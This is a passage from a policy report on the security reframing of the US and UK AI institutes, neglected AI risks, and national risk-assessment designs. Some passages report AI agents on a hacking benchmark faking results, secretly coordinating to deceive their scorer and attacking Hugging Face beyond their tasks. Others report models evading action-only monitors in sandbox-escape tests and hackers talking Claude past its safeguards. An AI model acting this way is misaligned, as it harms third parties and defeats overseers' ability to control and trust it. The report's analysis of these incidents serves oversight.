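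Some critics told the Associated Press that officials close to the president might alter or suppress test results to please the industry. Others thought the move could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because the White House has more reason to control the center's findings if the center matters more to it.

Britain's AI Safety Institute has grown under its new name, the AI Security Institute. Early in 2024 it had about two dozen researchers and 22 partner organizations. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It has since moved from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government.

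In October 2026 the British finance minister promised the institute another £120 million. At about $1.30 to the pound, that is roughly two years of its current budget, though the effect on annual spending depends on how long the money has to last. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also listed £165 million to detect and treat biological threats, £130 million for two cyber defense programs, and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. The government was more willing to pay for protection against biological and cyber threats than for research on employment. But the jobs research also received new money, so the security spending did not displace it.

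### What the institutes tested

The American institute was already testing models for national security risks in 2024. That November, it created a task force with several government departments and with intelligence and health agencies to examine nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military risks. In November and December, it and the British institute published joint tests of one of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's o1, which measured the models' skill in biology, cyberattacks and software development. Much of the work in the 2025 mandate had therefore begun under Biden.

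This work continued after the center was renamed. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that the center had found security problems in both companies' systems, again with British help, and had assisted American developers with AI security "for the last year". The assistance therefore began in about September 2024, some nine months before the renaming.

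The biggest change was the attention to Chinese models. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The center found that they lagged behind American models and that agents built on them were much more likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. It also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's version of events. NIST's research agreements no longer addressed misleading output, but the center took up that concern again when the output favored a rival state.

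The center then stopped publishing its research on the safety of AI systems. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why, and by November the center had not resumed, according to the Associated Press. In October, though, its partner Scale AI published DualChem, a test it had developed of AI's risks in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

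The center may still be testing despite its silence. Tests for weapons risks often depend on secret knowledge, so a center that concentrates on them may publish less even if it is doing more. But a shortage of staff or fear of offending the White House could also reduce what it publishes, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. If the center has simply become weaker, research on biological weapons has suffered along with everything else. The cause would then be a failure to fund and protect oversight, not one risk crowding out another.

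The work of Britain's AI Security Institute narrowed less than Kyle's announcement suggested. Of the seven research areas the institute lists as examples, three concern loss of control: whether AI systems behave as intended, how people can oversee systems that do not, and whether a system could copy itself or evade control. Two others, human influence and the resilience of society, are close to the "societal impacts" of the 2023 paper. The remaining two are cyberattacks and safeguards.

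Persuasion research is a good example of work that the institute continued after its name changed. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, the institute's researchers and their colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and the most persuasive models tended to make more inaccurate claims. A later study by the institute and Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Persuasion is easier than bias to present as a security problem because a hostile government could use it.

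Loss of control is also an awkward fit for security language, but funding for work on it has grown in Britain. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from the government and its partners for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The fund later grew to more than £27 million. In May 2024 the government had announced £8.5 million for grants on protecting society from AI's wider effects, such as deepfakes and failures in essential services. Some of the Alignment Project's money came from companies and charities, so the difference between the two sums does not directly reflect the government's priorities. Still, researchers were able to get money for work on loss of control under the "security" label.

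In a December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the institute warned that new models solve more hard problems without showing their reasoning, which people who oversee AI often read to find out what a model is trying to do. When the institute told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were better than earlier ones at getting past a monitor that saw only their actions.

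The AI Security Institute has also tested Chinese models, as Kyle promised when he said it would examine models "wherever they come from". It found that the best models that anyone can download, including the Chinese models DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, had cyber skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Officials worried about China can read this finding as news about a race, while those worried about crime can read the same finding as a warning of how soon hackers will get such tools.

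On November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree in 2027 on keeping AI working for humanity's benefit. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) summarized his main principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Loss of control, which a press release had omitted less than two years earlier, was now the subject of a British diplomatic campaign.

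### The network and the summits

The United States helped create an international network of AI safety institutes. NIST announced the plan in May 2024, and the members met in San Francisco that November. The ten members were the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States. They agreed to work together on testing models, assessing risks and dealing with AI-generated content, and announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

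In 2025 several members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested AI agents together in different languages. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name implies a more modest purpose, but members can still measure whether a model is dangerous.

The network grew alongside a series of AI summits, which changed in a different way.

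| Summit | Title | Main themes |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Misuse and loss of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | People, planet and progress |

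The first summit had the narrowest agenda. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, it would focus on misuse and loss of control because other bodies, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Council of Europe, were already working on other harms. Britain therefore set aside most harms from ordinary use at the summit more than a year before it renamed its institute. It did so without treating China as the main danger. China attended and signed the summit's declaration with the United States and more than 20 other countries.

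Later summit hosts added jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries to the agenda, and gave less time to loss of control. Hopes for economic development seem to have crowded out that risk more than the state-competition frame did. The French and Indian governments also wanted to attract investment, and a meeting about possible disasters does little to help with that.

The American and British governments refused to sign the Paris declaration. Britain objected that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. Vance set out the American position more clearly in his speech at the Paris summit. Both governments endorsed the declaration at the latest summit in the series, in New Delhi, but its commitments were voluntary. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

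### Rivalry, deregulation and the fate of bias

In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) described the American change as a turn from long-term risks and public accountability toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness". This description combines the desire for faster innovation with the fear of falling behind a rival. The two motives can lead to different policies, because fear of a rival can justify stricter rules as well as looser ones.

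Fear of China best explains the 2025 mandate's tasks of testing adversaries' models and looking for backdoors. It explains the order to fight foreign regulation less well, since the foreign rules that American technology companies complained about most came from the European Union, whose members are mostly American allies. Lutnick gave a domestic reason for the changes, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The loss of fairness research and content labeling also fits the administration's complaints about censorship better than it fits a contest with China.

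The sequence of events supports this reading. By the time Lutnick announced the new center, Trump had revoked Biden's order, ending the requirement that companies share safety data, and the campaign against state AI laws had begun. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described the new direction as "national security and deregulation".

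The state-competition frame also doesn't explain the center's small budget well. If the administration's overriding fear were that China might get ahead or hide dangerous code in its models, it would have good reason to spend more than $10 million a year on examining those models. The frame did add tasks without adding money, which could plausibly have reduced the staff time spent on other subjects. Confirming this would require records of what staff did before and after June 2025.

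Britain also dropped bias from its institute's work, although its Labour government had not campaigned against foreign AI rules or ordered researchers to remove ideological bias, and did not mention China when it announced the institute's new name. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that neither American hostility to regulation nor the contest with China is necessary for a government to exclude ordinary-use harms. A belief that a small technical institute should concentrate on the most severe dangers may be enough.

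The comparison would be stronger if the two governments had acted independently. Kyle announced the change three days after Vance's speech in Paris, when Britain wanted good relations with the new administration and investment from American AI companies. In the same press release, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to help the economy grow. British ministers may have chosen the word "security" partly because Washington would like it. They nevertheless kept loss of control within the institute's work and gave it more money, which suggests that a government using a security label still has considerable freedom to choose which risks to work on.

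The security mandate may have saved the American center. Trump revoked the order that led to its creation, but his administration kept the office, perhaps because testing for weapons and Chinese backdoors was easier to defend than "AI safety". This is an inference from what survived, and the office may also have been kept for other reasons. Its agreements were voluntary, so it placed few burdens on companies, and OpenAI later asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

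Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards, welcomed the new center. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, as saying that the institute's "core mission" would continue under another name. Carson added that lawmakers now had to make sure the center had enough resources and authority. Seventeen months later, the center had the same $10 million and no permanent director.

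## Which AI risks receive little attention, and where harm has occurred

A government neglects a risk when its effort falls short of what the risk's likely harm and the usefulness of further work would justify. A small budget or a narrow mandate at one office does not prove neglect, because other agencies may be handling the risk or nobody may know how to reduce it. For AI, rough figures exist on effort, harm and usefulness, but they come from separate studies that divide up the risks differently.

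### Expected harm and the value of further work

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate each risk's chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, both with no new measures and with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and companies. With such efforts, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5 percent to about 12 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and from 18 percent to 11 percent for concentration of power. For AI that pursues its own goals, it fell by 8 percentage points, to 9 percent.

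These drops are a rough guide to how useful further work would be. They describe the effect of a whole package of measures, but a budget office needs to know what the next million dollars would do. The survey did not specify the package, so each expert may have imagined a different one. A risk that starts high also has more room to fall.

### What federal documents cover

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues measured government effort on AI risks by examining 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 20, 2026. These included laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance from an archive at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A language model checked each document against the 24 kinds of risk in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalog that Peter Slattery and colleagues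 built from 74 earlier lists. The model recorded whether the document mentioned each risk and whether it set out detailed measures against it, usually in a paragraph or more.

The table sets some of these counts beside the experts' estimates.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe even with cost-effective measures | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 12% | 123 | 40 |
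| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and job losses | 11% | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 11% | 21 | 1 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 9% | 38 | 10 |
| Racing between developers or states | 7% | 251 | 41 |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 5–10% | 332 | 73 |
| Harm from interacting AI agents | 5–10% | 9 | 1 |

The count for weapons and cyberattacks could be either 112 or 160 documents, because the study's appendix swaps that category's definition with the one for fraud. The other number is the count for fraud.

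Nearly half of the documents mention security flaws in AI systems, while 3 percent mention concentration of power. Harm from interacting agents has the fewest mentions of any risk except AI welfare, which has none. Two earlier tallies, MIT's *Risk Subdomain* and CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, also rank AI welfare and interacting agents lowest, but they drew on the same archive, so they do not independently confirm the result.

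Some of the language model's labels may be wrong. Researchers chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. MIT warns that the model tended to label a risk as covered wherever a document used the language of governance, and MIT's *AI Governance Map* says the model understood one category, "governance failure", too poorly to support conclusions. The model may also have mislabelled some of the 251 documents on racing by treating a call to beat China as a warning about the dangers of racing.

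Low counts can also mislead, because the archive leaves out most laws that apply to AI but don't mention it. Antitrust law, for example, could limit the concentration of power, and pollution law already covers the power plants that supply data centers. The study gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order.

### Which sectors the documents mention

National security appears in 415 of the documents, or 61 percent, more than any other sector. Health care appears in 170 and finance in 93. Yet the experts typically rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks.

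Hung and colleagues turned this mismatch into a score. They converted each vulnerability rating from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mentioned the sector. A sector rated 5 that appears in 30 percent of the documents has a gap of 0.7 (1 − 0.3). If it were rated 3, the gap would be 0.2 (0.5 − 0.3). To combine a sector's 24 gaps, they took the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps extra weight. Finance had the largest score.

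The score can rank sectors, but it does not measure how much coverage is enough, since not every AI document should discuss banks. Banks and hospitals also follow many older rules that the archive omits. Some archive entries are single sections of longer laws, so one long defense bill could add many entries on national security.

The prominence of national security is what one would expect if a security frame shaped federal policy. But the study combines six years and three presidential terms into one total. It therefore shows that coverage was uneven but can't establish crowding out, because it doesn't show whether attention to finance or jobs fell as attention to security rose.

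### Research on safety and ethics

Research papers give a better record of change over time. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. "Safety" papers were about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. "Ethics" papers were about harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

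| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Safety papers as a share of all papers | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Ethics papers as a share of all papers | 4.6% | 6.0% |

These figures are relevant to the older complaint that warnings about extinction draw attention and money away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent sign of this among individuals, and the conference papers show no displacement in research either, since the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled. Their share rose slightly across all ten conferences. But at the seven that do not specialize in ethics, where most AI researchers publish, it had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025, while the share of safety papers reached 6.4 percent. Ethics research might also have grown faster without the boom in safety research.

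AI safety and AI ethics researchers form largely separate groups. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured 83.1 percent homophily, meaning that connections in the literature are mostly within each group. This makes it less likely that safety grew mainly by recruiting ethics researchers, though the two fields could still compete for grants, students and conference space.

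Few safety papers dealt directly with catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Nearly three-quarters were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave well. This count understates the work on loss of control, because each paper could have only one main topic and much research on interpretation and training is also meant to keep AI under control. AI companies and government institutes also publish many of their tests outside conferences.

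Ethics research also covered some risks far less than others. Fairness and privacy accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 4,226 ethics papers, while 58 were mainly about labor and 33 about environmental and societal impact. These small numbers are weak evidence of neglect, because economists and environmental scientists mostly publish elsewhere.

Silva was most concerned with harm to Black people. Only 8 of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. This was partly because the definitions classed most work on social bias as ethics. But only 3 of 254 papers about race described the harm in the vocabulary of safety, and that count did not depend on the classification. Safety researchers leave racial harm to others, but they did not displace research on it, since the number of race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025.

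### Funding for each group of risks

Funding is harder to compare. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a July 2026 post on LessWrong, lists about $242 million in individual safety grants for 2022 and 2023 and about $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026. By its count, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, with $159 million from the British institute alone. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that the effective altruism movement, long the field's main source of donations, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019.

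Philanthropy may since have regained the lead. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the field, is more than doubling its 2025 spending. Longview Philanthropy's reported total of money directed to AI risks since 2018 rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026. Some of these sums overlap, because donors fund one another.

Both lists sort the money by donor or type of research, not by the harm it is meant to prevent. A test of whether a model can hack into a computer, for example, is relevant to both misuse and loss of control. The lists also leave out most work on bias, jobs and privacy, so they can't show what share of the money each group of risks receives.

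A few foundation grants suggest that funding for work on AI's social harms did not collapse immediately when extinction risk made headlines in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. However, these grants are few and now three years old.

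Policy also does not fit well with the complaint that a focus on extinction crowds out other risks. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, privacy, fraud and jobs as well as dangerous models. Britain and the United States narrowed the work of their AI institutes in 2025, but the officials involved talked about security, growth and censorship, not extinction.

Companies' own rules give the critics better support. Silva notes that most safety frameworks from leading developers require action when a model could escape control or help with weapons or cyberattacks, but not when it discriminates. Two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers harm from ordinary use. Developers may handle discrimination under other policies, but most of these frameworks still give their staff a stronger reason to build tests for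 catastrophic risks than for discrimination.

### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from the press and the public. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in RockCyber's *AI Incident and Benchmark Trends*. Researchers at MIT use a language model to sort the incidents by type of risk. In MIT's *Incident Overview*, the largest category is harm by malicious actors, and the vast majority of those incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Failures and limitations of AI systems are the second-largest category.

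As AI improved from 2021 to 2025, fraud made up a growing share of each year's incidents in MIT's *Incident Timeline*, while the share from unreliable systems shrank. Tools that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents. MIT also classes about half of all incidents as intentional. Many of these involve people deceiving others for money, which doesn't require a foreign government's help.

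These counts reflect what people notice and report. Someone who loses savings to a fake video of a relative knows that a crime has occurred and may tell the police or a journalist, while someone harmed by a biased model may not notice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident Report 2026 February March April* (2026) describes such records as a fraction of what happens. It also stresses the value of non-English reports, because scams often exploit victims' trust in local people and institutions.

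Severity is especially hard to judge. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A count of "severe" incidents could therefore depend heavily on who rated them.

Incident data are worst at measuring rare disasters. Suppose a risk has a 20 percent chance of killing a million people within five years, close to the experts' estimate for a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities. Its expected toll is 200,000 deaths, but there is an 80 percent chance that five years of incident data would include no such disaster. A government that allocated money according to past incidents would spend nothing on that risk until after the disaster happened.

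### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A few incidents in 2026 involved unintended harm. The best documented began on July 8, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they all downloaded software through the same internal service, and some discovered they could use it to leave each other messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed the scoring system would read their records and disqualify them, so they organized large projects to deceive it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers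 share AI models, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized it went beyond their assigned tasks.

This account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed the records of about 1,300 agents, relying heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and its only payment for the work was free use of its models. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a "major warning shot".

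The attack fits the state-competition frame poorly because the agents belonged to OpenAI, an American company, and were not serving a foreign government. Restricting chip exports or searching Chinese models for hidden dangers would not have stopped them, but better isolation and closer monitoring of OpenAI's own tests might have. The attack also falls into the category of interacting agents, which only 9 of the 684 federal documents had mentioned by January. OpenAI agents also broke into an Australian Medicare portal in 2026. That case fits the frame poorly too, since the agents came from a company in a country allied with Australia, not from a hostile rival.

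Other cases fit much better. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers had persuaded Claude that they were testing a client's defenses. Anthropic said that Claude had done most of the work, though it sometimes invented results. The company had an interest in making its product look powerful and its monitoring look effective, but it also had to admit that a hostile group had got past its safeguards.

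Even in that case, the attackers used an American model, and its developer was the one in a position to detect them. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, a formula long used in national security. On this view, a government can reduce the danger by fixing weaknesses, whoever might exploit them. Stronger safeguards on Claude would have hindered the Chinese operation, and stronger isolation at OpenAI would have hindered the agents. The paper adds that weak oversight of a powerful AI system could turn the system into a threat. An official who looks only for foreign attackers could miss that possibility, but one who responds to fear of China by securing American laboratories would reduce both dangers.

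A few cases cannot show which kind of incident is more common, especially since spies try to stay hidden and companies may not disclose what their own agents do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent investigations, which could take weeks or months, into the causes of such incidents. Without them, the public record of loss of control will depend largely on what AI companies choose to reveal.

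### How good the evidence of neglect is

The evidence of neglect is strongest for loss of control, especially failures among interacting agents. Experts expected serious harm from these failures, very few federal documents addressed them, and a large incident followed within months of the study's cutoff. But the evidence is more about law and oversight than about research, where funding and the number of papers have grown quickly. Officials may also have responded since January.

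The gap between expected harm and coverage is as wide for concentration of power, job losses and environmental harm as it is for loss of control. Only one federal document sets out detailed measures against concentration of power. However, laws and research outside the AI field may fill part of the gap, and incident databases are poorly suited to recording such gradual harms.

The evidence of neglect is weaker for bias, privacy and misinformation. Of the 684 federal documents, 184 mention risks to privacy, 91 mention false information and 87 mention discrimination. Fairness and privacy also have large research literatures. There is good evidence that safety researchers and most company frameworks leave discrimination aside, but not that AI policy as a whole neglects it.

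The evidence of neglect is weakest for misuse. Weapons and cyberattacks are central to government testing and company frameworks, and federal documents discuss them fairly often. Fraud appears most often in the incident reports, which is a good reason to ask whether police and banks are doing enough about it. But the reports record harm, and a risk can cause great harm even when many people are working to reduce it.

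## Institutional designs that keep several risks in view

Governments have tried to stop one danger from dominating a field by changing what officials must plan for, protecting funding for unpopular subjects, dividing agencies and bringing in outsiders. Most of the evidence on these designs comes from single cases, which are more useful for understanding how each design works and fails than for measuring how much good it does.

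### All-hazards planning

Officials who plan for all hazards start from the consequences that many emergencies share, such as crowded hospitals, instead of from a single threat such as anthrax.

In December 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which put one senior official in the health department in charge of public health emergencies of every kind and required a national health security strategy every four years. The White House's National Biodefense Strategy of September 2018 covered natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and biological attacks together, and a committee under the health secretary was to coordinate the work.

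The broad purpose proved useful in 2020, when BARDA, the drug development agency that the 2006 law created, helped pay for Covid-19 vaccines. It already had legal authority, staff and experience with manufacturers. Without BARDA, Congress would probably have found another way to fund vaccines, but that might have taken longer.

A broad mandate does not guarantee broad spending, as the stockpile's purchases for anthrax and smallpox showed. The 2018 strategy had a similar weakness. GAO found in February 2020 that the agencies carrying it out had no clear process for deciding together how to use their resources. Each agency still controlled its own budget, so the strategy could cover three kinds of danger without shifting any money between them. Four months before publishing the strategy, the White House had also closed the National Security Council office for global health security and biodefense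 and moved its work to other offices.

Broad laws can lapse too, as parts of the 2006 law did in September 2023 when Congress did not renew them. There seems to be no study comparing deaths or losses in places with all-hazards plans to those in similar places without them.

### Scoring every risk on one scale

A vivid disaster can make one danger seem larger than all the others. A national risk assessment is meant to correct for this by having officials score every danger the same way on a regular schedule. Britain has a classified assessment and has published a version of it, the National Risk Register, since 2008.

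The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how the register assesses 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios, ranging from terrorist attacks to heatwaves. The department responsible for each risk describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. It then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen within five years, or within two years for attacks and other malicious acts.

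| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |

The upper limit of each likelihood band is about five times that of the band below, so officials need only a rough estimate to place a risk. They score impact by considering effects on human welfare, public behavior, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international order, and the score depends mainly on the most severe effects. A failure of the water supply, which few politicians give speeches about, scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, the same as a pandemic.

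Malicious risks are scored over two years and natural ones over five, which makes malicious risks look less likely than they would on equal terms. An attack with a 20 percent chance within two years scores 4. If the danger stays constant, its chance within five years is 1 − 0.8^2.5, or 43 percent, which would score 5. The scoring therefore doesn't favor security threats over natural ones. The government uses the shorter period because malicious threats change faster.

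Risks can also leave the list. Defence Online (2026) reports that the 2026 edition removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because Britain now depends on them less, and added seven risks, including interference in democracy and cyberattacks on water, data and police systems. Regular revisions and a threshold for inclusion make removals easier than in the American system that Drezner described.

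But a high score does not guarantee funding. Departments use the assessment for planning, and nobody seems to have tested whether their budgets give more money to risks with higher scores.

### How the register missed Covid-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found five major flaws in the way Britain assessed risks before the pandemic. The first was its reliance on a single influenza scenario. In 2019 the national assessment had two scenarios for human infectious disease: an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people and make 32.8 million ill, and an outbreak of any other new disease, which would kill 200 and make 2,000 ill.

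The death tolls in the two scenarios differed by a factor of 4,100, partly because officials had based the smaller one on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. The government's expert committee had called an event of that size likely but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The tolls also differed because officials left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario but assumed that basic contact tracing would control the disease in the smaller one.

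A government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defends using a worst case for every risk, on the grounds that officials might otherwise compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. In 2019 officials nearly did this, despite a rule meant to prevent it.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the assessment, told the Inquiry that planning for multiple pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that her office "did not realistically have the capacity". The narrow view of pandemics was therefore partly due to a shortage of staff. The Inquiry replied that SARS and MERS, a related disease, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. It also asked to see the national SARS plan that the assessments had cited for years, and was not satisfied that the plan had ever existed.

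Other governments in the United Kingdom could have caught the mistake, but they copied the method. Scottish officials mostly replaced the British population figures with Scottish ones. Wales relied on the British assessment, and Northern Ireland did not update its own between 2013 and January 2020.

### The Inquiry's advice and the government's answer

The Inquiry recommended assessing a range of scenarios for each risk, along with ways to prevent an emergency, the effects of several emergencies at once, the people most likely to suffer, and what the country could do in response. It also recommended giving less weight to likelihood, since an unlikely event can still be disastrous. That is sound advice for pandemics, but officials still need to consider likelihood to decide which risks to prepare for first, such as floods before asteroid strikes.

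The Inquiry's most disruptive proposal was to end the system in which one department leads preparations for an emergency that affects the whole country, and to put the Cabinet Office in charge. The health department, for example, could not order the Home Office to build health facilities at the border or settle the Treasury's objections to the cost of supporting businesses.

The UK Government (2025) accepted only part of this. It gave the Cabinet Office a larger role but kept the lead departments, arguing that these departments had the best knowledge and contacts. It agreed that planning should not depend on a single worst case alone, but kept the worst case as the benchmark for building general capabilities. The governments of all four nations rejected a single emergency strategy as "unwieldy".

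Progress since then has been slow on the part that failed, planning for multiple scenarios. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended this in September 2021, but in July 2026 the UK Government (2026) was still reviewing how to do it, with changes due from 2027. It had moved faster in other areas. Its pandemic scenario no longer assumed influenza, and its plans considered five routes of transmission. It had also held the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history and tried out independent panels to check plans for the most serious emergencies.

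### Putting AI on the scale

British officials class AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. They assess it by a different method from the sudden emergencies in the register, where AI has no entry of its own. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a chapter on AI and another on the dominance of global technology companies, which is closely related to concentration of power.

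This method suits job losses better than loss of control. When asked in a February 2026 parliamentary question whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the minister pointed to the analysis of chronic risks and to a separate AI risk register in the technology department, which included such scenarios (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The government published the 2026 national register on July 14, six days after OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face. That attack did no national damage to Britain, but it was sudden, unlike a chronic risk. If loss of control appears only on a technology department's list, ministers may never have to weigh it against a pandemic or a power failure.

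American law requires something closer to that comparison. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 directed the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) examined AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes for that assessment. The 30-year period is a useful correction to short horizons because it extends far beyond most politicians' time in office. But the law requires a new report only every ten years, which is slow for a technology changing as quickly as AI. ChatGPT had been public for less than a month when the law passed. No evaluation shows that the assessment has led agencies to shift money or staff.

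Australia has no national risk assessment, so the charity Good Ancestors used the British method for its *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, a survey of 64 experts. The experts estimated the chance that each of five AI threats would cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, then judged how severe the harm would be if it occurred. Moderate harm meant more than 9 deaths, more than 18 casualties or over A$20 million in costs.

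Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, reports that the experts considered loss of control the most dangerous threat. Their median rating for its impact was "catastrophic", meaning more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs. More than 93 percent thought existing government measures against it were inadequate. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article about the study, puts the chance of loss of control at 10 to 20 percent. It reports that the experts' top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, which they considered 40 to 50 percent likely to cause harm.

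The article's comparison of loss of control to pandemics, in likelihood and consequence, is inexact because the two estimates cover different events. British officials estimate the chance of a particular worst case, while the Australian experts estimated the chance of any harm above a fairly low threshold and rated its severity separately. Their 10 to 20 percent is therefore not the chance of a catastrophe. Even half that chance, however, would fall within the British band for pandemics, 5 to 25 percent.

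Good Ancestors wanted Australia to create an AI safety institute and pass an AI law, so it had an interest in alarming results. The survey also covered only AI threats, and experts might have scored AI differently if they had rated it alongside floods. The survey is mainly useful for showing that a government could rate AI on the same scale as its other emergencies.

### A fixed share for ethics

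Ring-fenced funding gives a less popular subject money that the dominant program cannot take. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, is a well-known example. In 1988 James Watson, who led the American project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), promised to spend part of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. The share began at about 3 percent, and a 1993 law required it to be at least 5 percent of the NIH genome center's budget.

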